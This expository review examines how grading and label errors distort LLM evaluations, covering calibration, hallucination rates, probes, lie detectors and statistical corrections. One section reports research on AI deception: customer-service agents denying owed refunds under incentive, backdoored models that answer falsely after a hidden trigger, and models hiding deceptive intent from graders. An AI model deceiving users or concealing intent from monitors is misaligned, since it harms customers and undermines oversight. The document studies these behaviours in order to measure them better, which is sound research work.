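At 0.8, the chosen rules withheld 81 more of the 115 correct answers to stop 11 more wrong ones. At 0.9, where the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a correct one, the extra caution seems to help. But that benefit depends on 19 answers with a raw confidence of exactly 0.9, and it becomes a loss of 1.4 if the system withholds those too. Caution alone doesn't explain the difference. When the thresholds were adjusted so that both approaches accepted about the same number of answers, the chosen rules let through 17 wrong answers and raw confidence let through 11.

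A repeat with 255 new questions gave a weaker result. Under exact-match labels, a recalibrated rule again did better than raw confidence, by 0.121, while under human labels raw confidence again did better, but only by 0.017 (95% interval −0.031 to 0.060). Counting the 32 abstentions as failures raised the latter difference to 0.051, with an interval that excluded zero. Here the researchers chose a single rule for all the groups, and the candidates' Brier scores were close together (0.116 to 0.135), so even a wrong choice could not have made the score much worse.

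Other graders led to the wrong rule less often. On the pilot answers, every language-model grader led to the same rule as the human labels. Containment led to a different one, although it missed only 19 correct answers instead of 48. In a test on 998 EVOUNA answers, exact match and token F1 led to a clearly inferior rule, while the rules chosen with the other graders, including FactForm, came within 0.002 of the best. The identity holds for any data, but the evidence that label errors can switch the choice to a clearly worse rule comes mainly from one small pilot with a very strict grader.

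### How much error published results can absorb

Wei and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to answer SimpleQA questions and state their confidence as a percentage. They used a language model to grade the answers, sorted the answers into 15 equal bins, and plotted accuracy against confidence. All the curves lay well below the diagonal, so Wei and colleagues concluded that models "consistently overstate their confidence".

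Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, ran a similar test with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and his figures show how much grading error the conclusion could survive. Suppose a model is overconfident in every bin and the grader makes only strict errors. The errors explain the whole gap if the true accuracy is the measured accuracy plus the ECE, which requires

*s* = ECE / (measured accuracy + ECE).

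| Model and test | Measured accuracy | ECE | Strict error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8% | 0.750 | 90% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35% | 0.450 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 81% | 0.104 | 11% |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 90% | 0.071 | 7% |

Label errors do not overturn SimpleQA's conclusion that the models are overconfident. In OpenAI's check, the grader wrongly rejected less than 2% of correct answers. Even if it had rejected 42% of them, as exact match did in the pilot, correcting those errors would not close the gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy. Faulty answer keys affect about 3% of questions and add little error. If the grader accepted wrong answers, the models would be even more overconfident than they appear.

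The TriviaQA results are much less secure. A strict error rate of 7% is ordinary, and the rate in EVOUNA's labels is about 8%. GPT-4o may be well calibrated on these questions, so Chhikara's ECE of 0.071 is only weak evidence that it is overconfident.

Wei and colleagues also conclude that larger models are better calibrated, a pattern that strict errors would tend to obscure. At equal error rates, a more accurate model has more correct answers marked wrong, so it looks more overconfident. Question selection limits the claim more, because the question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had answered incorrectly. Given what Michael and colleagues found about difficulty, the models are probably less overconfident on ordinary questions.

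A second SimpleQA chart is less reliable. SimpleQA asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy roughly agreed. But SimpleQA grouped the answers by string matching, so two wordings of the same answer count separately and the frequency comes out too low. Better grouping would raise the confidence and could make o1-preview look overconfident. Marking correct answers wrong also lowers the measured accuracy, so the agreement could be partly a coincidence of two errors offsetting each other.

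*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast between hard and easy tests. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, OpenAI's o1 was 93% confident and 8% accurate, a gap too large for grading errors to plausibly explain. On GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems, o1 was 100% confident and 96.4% accurate, so its calibration would be perfect if the remaining 3.6% were all label errors. o3 was underconfident, with 84% confidence and 96.7% accuracy. Strict errors, which mark correct answers as wrong, can't explain this because they would make the underconfidence look smaller.

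*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the original HLE benchmark and on a version in which experts had revised faulty questions and answer keys. Calibration error was measured as a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, original → revised | Calibration error, original → revised |
|---|---|---|
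| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 |

Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points for the seven models with published figures. On only the questions with revised text or keys, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28. The models were still overconfident, but less so than the faulty questions had made them appear. Some of the improvement may come from clearer questions, which are easier to answer. The experts also consulted models' answers during the review, which could have biased the new keys towards those answers.

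Corrections of this size matter more as models improve. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in November 2026, the second-ranked model had 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of only 20. If faulty items add 7 to 10 points for this model too, they account for up to half of its error.

### Hallucination and abstention rates

Calibration error and hallucination rate measure different things. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows this with a model that always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero if every answer is wrong and the maximum if every answer is right. Researchers therefore report hallucination rates separately, and label errors distort those rates too.

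If a model never abstains and a fraction π of its answers is correct, the observed hallucination rate is

π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *l*).

Even a perfect model therefore appears to hallucinate at the rate *s* at which the matcher marks correct answers false. If the matcher mislabels 3% of correct answers and 3% of false ones, true hallucination rates of 2% and 1% appear as 4.9% and 3.9%. A developer who halved the number of false answers would seem to have cut it by only a fifth.

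Scores that penalise wrong answers magnify the problem. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*p* for a wrong answer. With *p* = 9, each strict error lowers the total by 10 points instead of 1. A model that answers everything and is right 91% of the time has a true average score of 0.10. With the same 3% errors it would get −0.15, so a model that refused every question would appear better.

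Graders can also confuse wrong answers with abstentions. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of SimpleQA, found that the original grading prompt too readily marked irrelevant answers, garbled text and false refusals as "not attempted", and revised the prompt to count them as incorrect. This confusion leaves accuracy unchanged but lowers the hallucination rate and raises the abstention rate.

Marking wrong answers as abstentions distorts results most for models that often abstain. In Wei and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Haiku had 5.1% of its answers marked correct, 19.6% incorrect and 75.3% not attempted. If a tenth of those abstentions were really wrong answers, its hallucination rate would rise to 27.1%, and its accuracy on attempted questions would fall from 20.6% to 15.8%. For GPT-4o, which left only 1% of questions unattempted, the same mistake would change the hallucination rate by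 0.1 percentage points.

Label errors can change how often a system abstains in use, as well as how often it appears to. *IntroConformal* (2026) describes a method that removes doubtful claims from a model's descriptions of images. It uses labelled claims to set a confidence threshold that keeps the risk of false claims below a limit. The researchers flipped some of these labels at random and then measured the results against the true ones:

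| Labels flipped | Abstention | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 0.054 |
| 5% | 53.5% | 0.012 |
| 10% | 67.8% | 0.001 |
| 15% | 77.1% | below 0.001 |

The flipped labels made the model look less reliable than it was, so the method set a higher threshold. The system stayed within its limit on false claims but became much less useful. Lenient errors on high-confidence claims would instead lower the threshold and let through more false claims than the limit allows.

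## Labels for lie detectors and trained probes

Researchers train a detector on one set of labelled answers and test it on another. If the same grader labels both sets, the detector can learn the grader's mistakes and be scored as correct when it repeats them. Lie detectors have a further problem, because their labels must reflect what the model believed as well as what it stated.

### One grader for fitting and testing

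Suppose a model gives 400 answers. Of these, 200 are correct, and 100 of the correct answers are long. The grader makes no mistakes on short answers but rejects every long one. The table compares a probe that tracks the truth with a probe fitted to the grader's labels.

| Answers | Truth | Grader's label | Truth probe | Fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short | correct | correct | high | high |
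| 100 long | correct | incorrect | high | low |
| 200 short and long | incorrect | incorrect | low | low |

The truth probe has a true AUROC of 1.00. The fitted probe doesn't separate the long correct answers from the incorrect ones, so its true AUROC is 0.75. Under the grader's labels, the fitted probe scores 1.00 and the truth probe 0.83.

A held-out test set does not expose this problem, because the grader rejects long answers there too. More training data only helps the probe learn the pattern more exactly. A probe with enough data can't learn random errors, because nothing about an answer predicts them, so they lower its measured score.

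*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe on a model's hidden layers, using GPT-4o's correctness labels for both fitting and testing. Under the grading prompt, GPT-4o must reject an answer that introduces "incorrect, conflicting, or extra information", so it can mark a correct answer wrong for including an additional true detail. On TriviaQA answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87 with the question alone and 0.94 with both the question and the answer. Some of that gain may come from the probe detecting elaborate answers that GPT-4o tends to reject.

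The probe also did well on datasets it was not trained on. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o labelled all the datasets with the same prompt, and the probe could have learned patterns in that labelling. Semantic entropy, one of the methods the probe beat, is not trained on labels and so could not have learned them.

### TRIVIA+ and its four sets of noisy labels

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* separately measures how wrong labels affect training and testing. It introduces TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 responses from three models to questions that come with a source document. Annotators checked each sentence of a response against the document. A response counts as a hallucination if the document contradicts or doesn't support any of its sentences, except remarks that don't bear on the question. By this standard, 35% of the responses are hallucinations.

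Up to six people labelled each response, but the task was hard. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.46. The final human labels, which the paper treats as clean, therefore probably contain errors too.

The researchers made four noisy versions of these labels:

- **Language model:** a model judges each response against the document.
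- **Dissenting annotator:** the labels of one or more randomly chosen annotators replace the final labels wherever they differ.
- **Dissenting labels:** individual dissenting votes, drawn at random from all annotators, replace final labels.
- **Random flips:** a random share of the labels is reversed.

The paper gives the noise level as 15% throughout. But the language model's labels match the human ones only 74.9% of the time, so about 25% are wrong.

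The next table gives the measured accuracy of five detectors on each set of test labels. SelfCheckGPT compares a response with other responses to the same question. The three judges are Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different versions of one prompt, and the last detector is a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on human labels.

| Detector | Human labels | Random flips | Dissenting labels | Dissenting annotator | Language model |
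|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 75.7% | 57.8% | 69.2% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Judge | 74.9% | 66.4% | 70.7% | 72.4% | – |
| Judge with three examples | 73.8% | 65.6% | 68.4% | 71.6% | 93.0% |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 71.8% | 64.8% | 67.0% | 69.9% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 72.7% | 60.5% | 66.5% | 71.6% | 68.5% |

A simple formula explains most of these changes. Let *e* be the share of wrong labels and *r* the detector's true accuracy on the responses with wrong labels. On those responses, each right verdict looks like a mistake and each mistake looks right, so

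measured accuracy = true accuracy + *e*(1 − 2*r*).

Wrong labels therefore flatter a detector only if it gets more than half of the mislabelled responses wrong. For the judge with three examples, the figures imply these values of *r*:

| Test labels | Accuracy on mislabelled responses | Change in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 77% | −8.2 points |
| Dissenting labels | 68% | −5.4 points |
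| Dissenting annotator | 57% | −2.2 points |
| Language model | 12% | +19.2 points |

Random flips affect easy and hard responses equally. Human dissent is probably more common on hard responses, where detectors also make mistakes, so it lowers measured accuracy less. The paper calls the results with human dissent "similar" and suggests that the detectors' errors offset each other there. But all ten accuracies are lower than with the final human labels, so the errors offset each other only partly.

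Labels from a language model have the opposite effect on the two modified judges. The model that produced the labels appears to be the unmodified judge, since both use the same prompt and have the same 74.9% accuracy. Adding three examples to that prompt changes few of the judge's verdicts, so the new version repeats most of the original's mistakes, which then match the labels and count as correct. The judge with the optimised prompt scores 91.3% under these labels, far above SelfCheckGPT, although under human labels that judge is the least accurate of the five detectors and SelfCheckGPT is the most accurate.

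F1 can hide such changes. For the fine-tuned Mistral, the language-model judge's labels lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 68.5% but raised F1 from 0.663 to 0.708. The judge's published precision and recall imply that it labels about 47% of responses as hallucinations, compared with 35% for the annotators. This higher rate alone makes a high F1 easier to reach. A detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.52 with the annotators' labels and 0.64 with the judge's.

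Wrong labels can also affect a detector's measured accuracy by changing its threshold. When labels were flipped at random, SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned Mistral lost 18 and 12 points of accuracy, although the formula predicts losses of only about 7 or 8. For these two detectors alone, the researchers chose thresholds to maximise F1 on the test labels, so the flips probably moved the thresholds as well.

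Noise in the training labels did much less harm. The researchers fitted the fine-tuned Mistral to each noisy set and tested it against the human labels:

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |
| Dissenting labels | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Dissenting annotator | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Language model | 0.643 | 70.1% |

The judges that use labelled examples in the prompt barely changed, presumably because they use so few. The paper's introduction describes noise that depends on the response as more harmful than random noise, but its results section reports no significant difference. The F1 scores agree with the results section, while the accuracies weakly support the introduction. With 645 test responses, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the data can't show which is right.

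In these experiments, wrong training labels lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points, while wrong test labels changed it by up to 20. The paper did not test using the same judge's labels for both training and testing, as Bhatnagar and colleagues do. In that setup, a detector that initially shared none of the judge's mistakes could learn them in training and score higher for repeating them in testing.

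### A detector unharmed by coin-flip labels

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, report a detector that wrong labels do not harm at all. It uses token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The labels serve only to pick out non-hallucinated answers, whose token entropies form a reference distribution. If F(*x*) is the share of reference entropies at or below *x*, an answer's score is

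√(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)),

and a high score suggests a hallucination.

The researchers randomly flipped some of the labels used to build the reference distribution and repeated this 30 times for each of 80 model-dataset combinations. The median AUROC was 0.6531 with no flips, 0.6532 with 10% flipped and 0.6530 with 50% flipped. They conclude that the detector can work with noisy labels "without any performance penalty".

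If half of the labels are flipped at random, they carry no information, and the reference set becomes a random half of all the answers, hallucinated or not. A detector that does equally well with such labels was getting almost nothing from correct labels. A version that uses no labels also scores 0.6531.

In the formula, F never decreases, so an answer with both a higher mean and a higher maximum entropy than another can't get a lower score, whatever the reference distribution. The labels can change the order of two answers only when one has the higher mean and the other has the higher maximum. A trained probe lacks this robustness because it learns how to rank answers from its labels.

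The experiment also does not change the test labels, which come from a language model. The same 500 answers per combination supply both the reference distribution and the test. If the language model's grading errors depend on entropy, the AUROC of 0.65 could be too high or too low, and flipping reference labels would not reveal it.

### When a false answer is a lie

Bhatnagar and colleagues compare their probe to a "lie detector", but the probe's labels only record whether answers are correct, and a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. TruthfulQA, for example, tests for falsehoods that models pick up from human text, and a model that repeats a popular misconception may well believe it.

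A grader can also mistake a confused answer for a deceptive one. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on DolusChat, a dataset of scenarios in which an assistant holds sensitive information. In one scenario, an intruder had accessed a database of farmers' transactions. The small model Qwen3-0.6B admitted "a significant breach", but it called the stolen records "fertile data" and put the number of affected farmers at 3,000, a figure absent from the listed facts. The response is labeled "deceptive", although it reads more like a confused attempt to disclose the breach.

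To call a false statement a lie, researchers need evidence of what the model believed. One way to get it is to ask the model neutrally, as Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark does. KnownLieBench, introduced in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), does this with customer service agents. Before each conversation, with no customer present and no incentive to deny the claim, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and states whether the customer is entitled to a remedy such as a refund. A conversation counts towards the deception rate only if a remedy is owed and the model recognised this.

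The tested models recognised 89% to 100% of valid claims. In control conversations without a conflicting incentive, they made false claims at most 2.1% of the time. Ignorance therefore explains few of the false claims they make when the company has a reason to refuse.

But the check covers only the entitlement. An agent might also invent a fee or a deadline, and the check can't show whether the agent believed it. When the agents had an incentive but no instruction to lie, about a third of the counted lies came from conversations where the agent disclosed the owed remedy. Leaving these out lowers the average deception rate from 21.9% to 14.7%.

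Another way is to put the fact in the prompt. In one MASK scenario, the system prompt tells a phone company's chatbot that a new phone has a known battery defect, and a customer then asks whether such a defect exists. The chatbot probably knows about the defect if it understood the prompt, but the Qwen example suggests that small models sometimes don't understand the prompt.

Other studies look in the model's reasoning for evidence of what it believes. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives models software tasks with impossible requirements. It labels a response deceptive if the model recognises the conflict but still presents the goal as achievable, and "Hallucination or Capability Failure" if the model never notices the conflict.

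Some training sets don't take into account what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one version of their lie detector on 612 simple statements, using false ones such as "The largest flower in the world is the daisy" as examples of deceptive responses. The probed model did not choose to make these statements, so the detector learns to recognise falsehood rather than lying. Detectors trained on other datasets raised many more false alarms on DolusChat than those trained on DolusChat itself. The mismatch in labels may be one reason, but the topics and formats also differed.

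Asking a model directly can fail too. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), models rated how likely their own answers were to be true. Low ratings were a good sign of deception in most tests. But some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger rated their false answers as very likely true. Either the training changed what these models believe or it taught them to misreport it, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

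### How well deception graders agree with people

Most of these studies use a language model to label deception and compare its verdicts with human ones on a small sample.

| Study | Sample | Agreement with humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 50 responses | 86% | 76% to 94% |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 responses | 94% | 88% to 97% |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | 60 conversations | 93% | 83% to 97% |

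Hollinsworth and colleagues published their interval, and the other two come from a standard approximation. All three intervals overlap, so the figures do not show that one grader is better than another. Cundy and Gleave's earlier study of the same lie-detector method reported 91% agreement, which is also within the interval around 86%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also report a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.72. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, kappa is twice the agreement minus 1, so its interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.88, which is wide enough to include both a mediocre grader and a very good one.

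This uncertainty affects their main result, that undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Honest responses that the grader wrongly labels deceptive will often pass the lie detector and then count as undetected deception. The grader disagreed with the human annotator on 7 of the 50 responses, about half of which were honest. If half of those disagreements were honest responses labeled deceptive, the grader would mislabel about 14% of honest responses, which equals the largest model's entire rate of undetected deception. The downward trend could still be real, but if small models write more confused answers that the grader mislabels as lies, part of the trend is due to grading error.

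*LH-Deception* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.73 on 155 rounds of interaction, but the rounds come from only 10 long conversations. If grading errors within a conversation have a correlation of just 0.1, the 155 rounds carry about as much information as 63 independent ones, and the interval for kappa widens from roughly ±0.11 to ±0.17. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception in a multi-agent game, had people check 24 of 392 runs. One annotator matched the grader on 83% of them, with an interval of about 64% to 93%. Chance-corrected agreement among the three annotators was 0.71, so even a perfect grader could not have matched all of them closely.

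KnownLieBench accepted a grader only if, on each of two sets of 30 conversations, its kappa was at least 0.70 and people rejected no more than 15% of its lie labels. Two of five candidates passed. The researchers chose GPT-5.1, which had kappas of 0.80 and 0.83. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because its kappa was 0.64 on one set, despite being 1.00 on the other.

Such a swing is not surprising with 30 conversations in each set. If half of them contain lies, a kappa of 0.70 requires 26 matching verdicts. A grader that agrees with people 90% of the time in the long run would fall short of 26 on at least one set about 32% of the time. One that agrees 80% of the time would pass on both sets about 7% of the time. The standard therefore rejects poor graders more reliably than it accepts good ones.

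The 15% limit applies to the share of lie labels that are wrong, not to the false positive rate, so a grader that meets the limit here could exceed it where lies are rarer. GPT-5.1 reported lies in at most 2.1% of the control conversations for any model, which is somewhat reassuring.

The researchers also regraded stored conversations from three models with each rejected or alternative grader. Every grader found more lies under instruction than under incentive alone, but these graders' deception rates differed from GPT-5.1's by 3 to 7 points on average and by up to 20 points in single settings. Some of the difference came from a bug that counted a grader's unreadable output as "no lie". Comparisons between conditions therefore look more reliable than any single deception rate.

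High agreement with people still doesn't prove that a label is right, because people can't observe a model's beliefs either. Asad and colleagues' grader had an F1 of 0.92 against the majority verdict of human annotators, but they note that no ground truth for deception exists. On 600 responses, the grader's kappa with three other language models was 0.63, 0.60 and 0.39. The margins of error are only about ±0.07, so the graders do apply the same definition differently.

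The labels may also favour the detector being tested. The grader reads the model's reasoning and labels a response deceptive only if it finds enough evidence of an attempt to mislead. If the model openly plans a false answer, the grader will probably notice, and the model will probably also give that answer a low probability of being true. But a model that hides its intent may be labelled "not deceptive" and also give its false answer a high probability, in which case the test counts the detector's failure as a success. The AUROC of up to 0.89 for lies the model was not asked to tell could therefore overstate how well the detector catches hidden lies, which matter most.

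## Auditing a grader and correcting for its errors

Researchers estimate how often a grader errs by having people label some of the answers it graded. These answers form the audit sample, which many papers call a calibration set. Comparing the human labels with the grader's gives the strict and lenient error rates, *s* and *l*. Researchers can also use the comparison to correct results computed from the grader's labels on the full test. Accuracy is fairly easy to correct, but AUROC and calibration are harder because the simplest corrections for them assume independent errors.

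### An audit step by step

1. Grade every answer and freeze the grades before anyone starts labelling, so that nobody can tune the grader to fit the human labels.
2. Draw the audit sample. A random sample is simplest, but errors are more common where graders disagree, so it helps to include more of those answers. Record each answer's chance of selection.
3. Have two people label each answer independently, without seeing any grades. If the aim is to measure truth and not agreement with the key, hide the key as well.
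4. Have a third person settle the disagreements.
5. Weight each answer by one divided by its chance of selection, and calculate *s* and *l* with confidence intervals.

Feng and colleagues followed these steps in the EVOUNA audit described earlier, in which each of the 233 randomly drawn answers represents about 3.6 answers. They also set their success criteria and sealed the analysis code before labelling began, which kept them from choosing an analysis that favoured their own grader.

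A hypothetical audit shows why the weights matter. Suppose several graders disagree on 150 of 1,000 answers, and annotators label all 150 plus a random 150 of the remaining 850.

| | Disputed | Undisputed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers audited | 150 of 150 | 150 of 850 |
| Weight | 1 | 5.67 |
| Correct, according to the annotators | 100 | 105 |
| Correct but rejected by the grader | 60 | 3 |
| Incorrect, according to the annotators | 50 | 45 |
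| Incorrect but accepted by the grader | 15 | 3 |

Without weights, the strict error rate would be 63/205, or 31%. With weights, it is (60 + 17)/(100 + 595), or 11%. Weighting also lowers the lenient error rate from 19% to 10%.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three strict errors among the undisputed answers, since each counts as almost six in the estimate. A 95% interval for the strict error rate runs from about 9% to 16%. Auditing only the disputed answers would avoid this uncertainty but miss every mistake that all the graders share.

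The rate *l* at which a grader accepts incorrect answers is hard to estimate for strong models, because they give few incorrect answers. A random audit of 200 answers from a model with 95% accuracy contains only about 10 incorrect ones. If the grader accepts one of the 10, the 95% interval for *l* runs from 2% to 40%. Oversampling the answers that the grader rejected would find more incorrect answers for the same effort, but the estimate of *l* would then need weights that correct for the oversampling.

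### Errors in the human labels

Chance-corrected agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.74 in Feng and colleagues' audit and 0.88 on Ilia and Aziz's TriviaQA answers. If half the answers are correct and two annotators each make independent errors at a rate *e*, kappa equals (1 − 2*e*)². The two kappas then correspond to error rates of about 7% and 3% per annotator. Adjudication removes most independent errors but can't catch mistakes that both annotators make on the same answer.

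Even small human error rates can distort an audit of a strong model's answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the grader and the human labelers each reject 3% of correct answers and accept 3% of incorrect ones, with all errors independent. For every 1,000 answers, the labelers reject 27 correct ones, and the grader accepts 26 of those. The audit counts these 26 as lenient errors, so the lenient error rate *l* appears to be 23% instead of 3%. The strict error rate barely changes. It is therefore worth having an adjudicator recheck the answers that the labelers rejected and the grader accepted.

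Some material is much harder to label than trivia. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* reports a study in which PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists, working without help, labelled only 60.8% of those correctly. Checking one claim could mean reading and combining several long sources, so this figure is a poor guide to how well people label short factual answers.

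The specialists were much more accurate when they reviewed disputes. Whenever an AI fact checker disagreed with the existing label, it supplied evidence and a written rationale. A specialist then compared these with the rationale for the existing label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%.

This procedure gives up blind labelling, so the labels could drift towards the verdicts of the systems under test. The hidden claims offer some protection because their answers are known in advance. *DeepFact* (2026), the paper behind the study, also reports that in a check about a month later for its test set of 621 claims, experts agreed with their earlier decisions 92.7% of the time. They could see the AI systems' verdicts and rationales, so the figure measures consistency, not accuracy. Annotators could instead label every answer blind, then relabel only the disputed answers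 after seeing the evidence, keeping both labels on record.

### Correcting accuracy

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. If a fraction π of the answers is truly correct, the grader marks a fraction

*p* = π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)*l*

as correct. Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

π = (*p* − *l*) / (1 − *s* − *l*).

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 (*s* = 0.1) and a specificity of 0.7 (*l* = 0.3) marks 66% of the answers correct. The true accuracy is then (0.66 − 0.30)/0.60, or 60%. As a check, if 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, the grader accepts 540 of those and 120 of the 400 incorrect ones, for a total of 660, or 66%.

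This grader overstates accuracy for any model below 75%, where lenient errors outnumber strict ones, and understates it for any model above.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected figure. With *n* graded answers and an audit sample of *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect answers, it is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)²*l*(1 − *l*)/*m*₀ + π²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (1 − *s* − *l*)².

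The first term shrinks as the grader labels more answers, which takes little effort. The other two shrink only with more human labels. The divisor magnifies all three, so the correction is almost useless when *s* + *l* is close to 1.

Lee and colleagues state that about 200 audited answers are enough for a 95% interval shorter than 0.1. In their example, the error rates are the same but the grader marks only 30% of answers correct. The corrected accuracy is then 0, and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below 0. Even so, their formula gives a length of about 0.13 for 200 answers split evenly between correct and incorrect, so they may mean 200 of each. In the 66% case, 200 answers give an interval about 0.17 long, from roughly 52% to 68%, and shortening it to 0.1 takes about 560 answers.

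The best split of the audit between correct and incorrect answers depends on the model. In the 66% case, an even split is nearly ideal. For a model with 95% accuracy and the same grader, the formula allocates over 90% of the audit to correct answers, because *s* then matters much more than *l*. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about 10 answers of each kind to estimate the error rates before choosing the split.

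### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen formula takes only the error rates from the audit. It doesn't use the share of audited answers that people judged correct, although in a random sample that share is already an estimate of the model's accuracy.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses it. The method starts from the grader's accuracy figure on the full test and subtracts the average amount by which the grader overstated accuracy in the audit sample. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

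estimate = human accuracy in the audit + λ × (grader's accuracy on the full test − grader's accuracy in the audit).

Suppose people judge 58% of the audited answers correct, while the grader accepts 63% of those answers and 66% of the answers on the full test. The audit sample was then probably a little harder than average, and PPI++ with λ = 0.64 raises the estimated accuracy from 58% to 59.9%.

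The weight λ sets how much the grader counts. At 0 the estimate uses only human labels, and at 1 it is essentially ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the λ that gives the smallest variance. For a very large test it is

λ = π(1 − *s* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

which is 0.64 in the 66% case. As the grader gets worse λ approaches 0, so a useless grader does no harm.

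The published variance formulas show how many randomly chosen answers people must label in the 66% case for an interval of length 0.1, if the grader has labelled a very large test:

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 589 |
| Human labels alone | 369 |
| PPI | 271 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 227 |

With this grader, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs more human labels than an estimate from human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. For binary labels, they show that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the smallest variance possible without further assumptions.

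With that λ, PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to a simple calculation. It uses *a* and *b*, the shares of the grader's rejections and acceptances that are mistakes:

π = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

In the 66% case, 120 of the 660 accepted answers are wrong and 60 of the 340 rejected answers are correct, so there are again 540 + 60 = 600 correct answers. Researchers can estimate *a* and *b* directly by drawing separate random samples from the accepted and rejected answers.

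PPI does worse when the audit sample doesn't represent the test. Suppose researchers audit the grader on an easy dataset, where the model is right 90% of the time, then use the results to correct its score on the test, where it is right 60% of the time. With *s* = 0.1 and *l* = 0.3 on both, the grader marks 84% of the easy answers correct, which understates accuracy by 6 points. PPI adds those 6 points to the 66% of test answers the grader marks correct and gets 72%. Rogan-Gladen still gets 60%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But this advantage depends on *s* and *l* staying the same on both datasets. Drawing the audit sample from the test avoids the problem.

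Several extensions help when human labels are scarce. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* divides the answers into groups and finds that simple groupings can make the estimates considerably more precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation* combines information across related tasks that have only a handful of labels each.

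A precise accuracy estimate for each model doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of the models. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), PPI with human labels for 5% of the data produced rankings that correlated at 0.77 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.89) with the true ones on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

Researchers can avoid the expense of auditing every model separately by estimating *s* and *l* on one model's answers and reusing them for others, but only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model.

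Correcting a model's score with a grader's error rates on other systems can fail badly. If researchers corrected InstructGPT's exact-match score of 12.6% using exact match's error rates on systems trained to give short answers, they would estimate its accuracy at 16% to 18%. Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators put it at 71.4%.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) warns that reused error rates can reverse a comparison between two models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose known answers give the true accuracies. The table shows his results with Mistral Large as the grader. Youden's J is 1 − *s* − *l*, so a perfect grader scores 1 and a grader no better than chance scores 0. The gaps are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, and the corrected gaps have 95% intervals.

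| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma's answers | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| True gap | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Gap from raw grades | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
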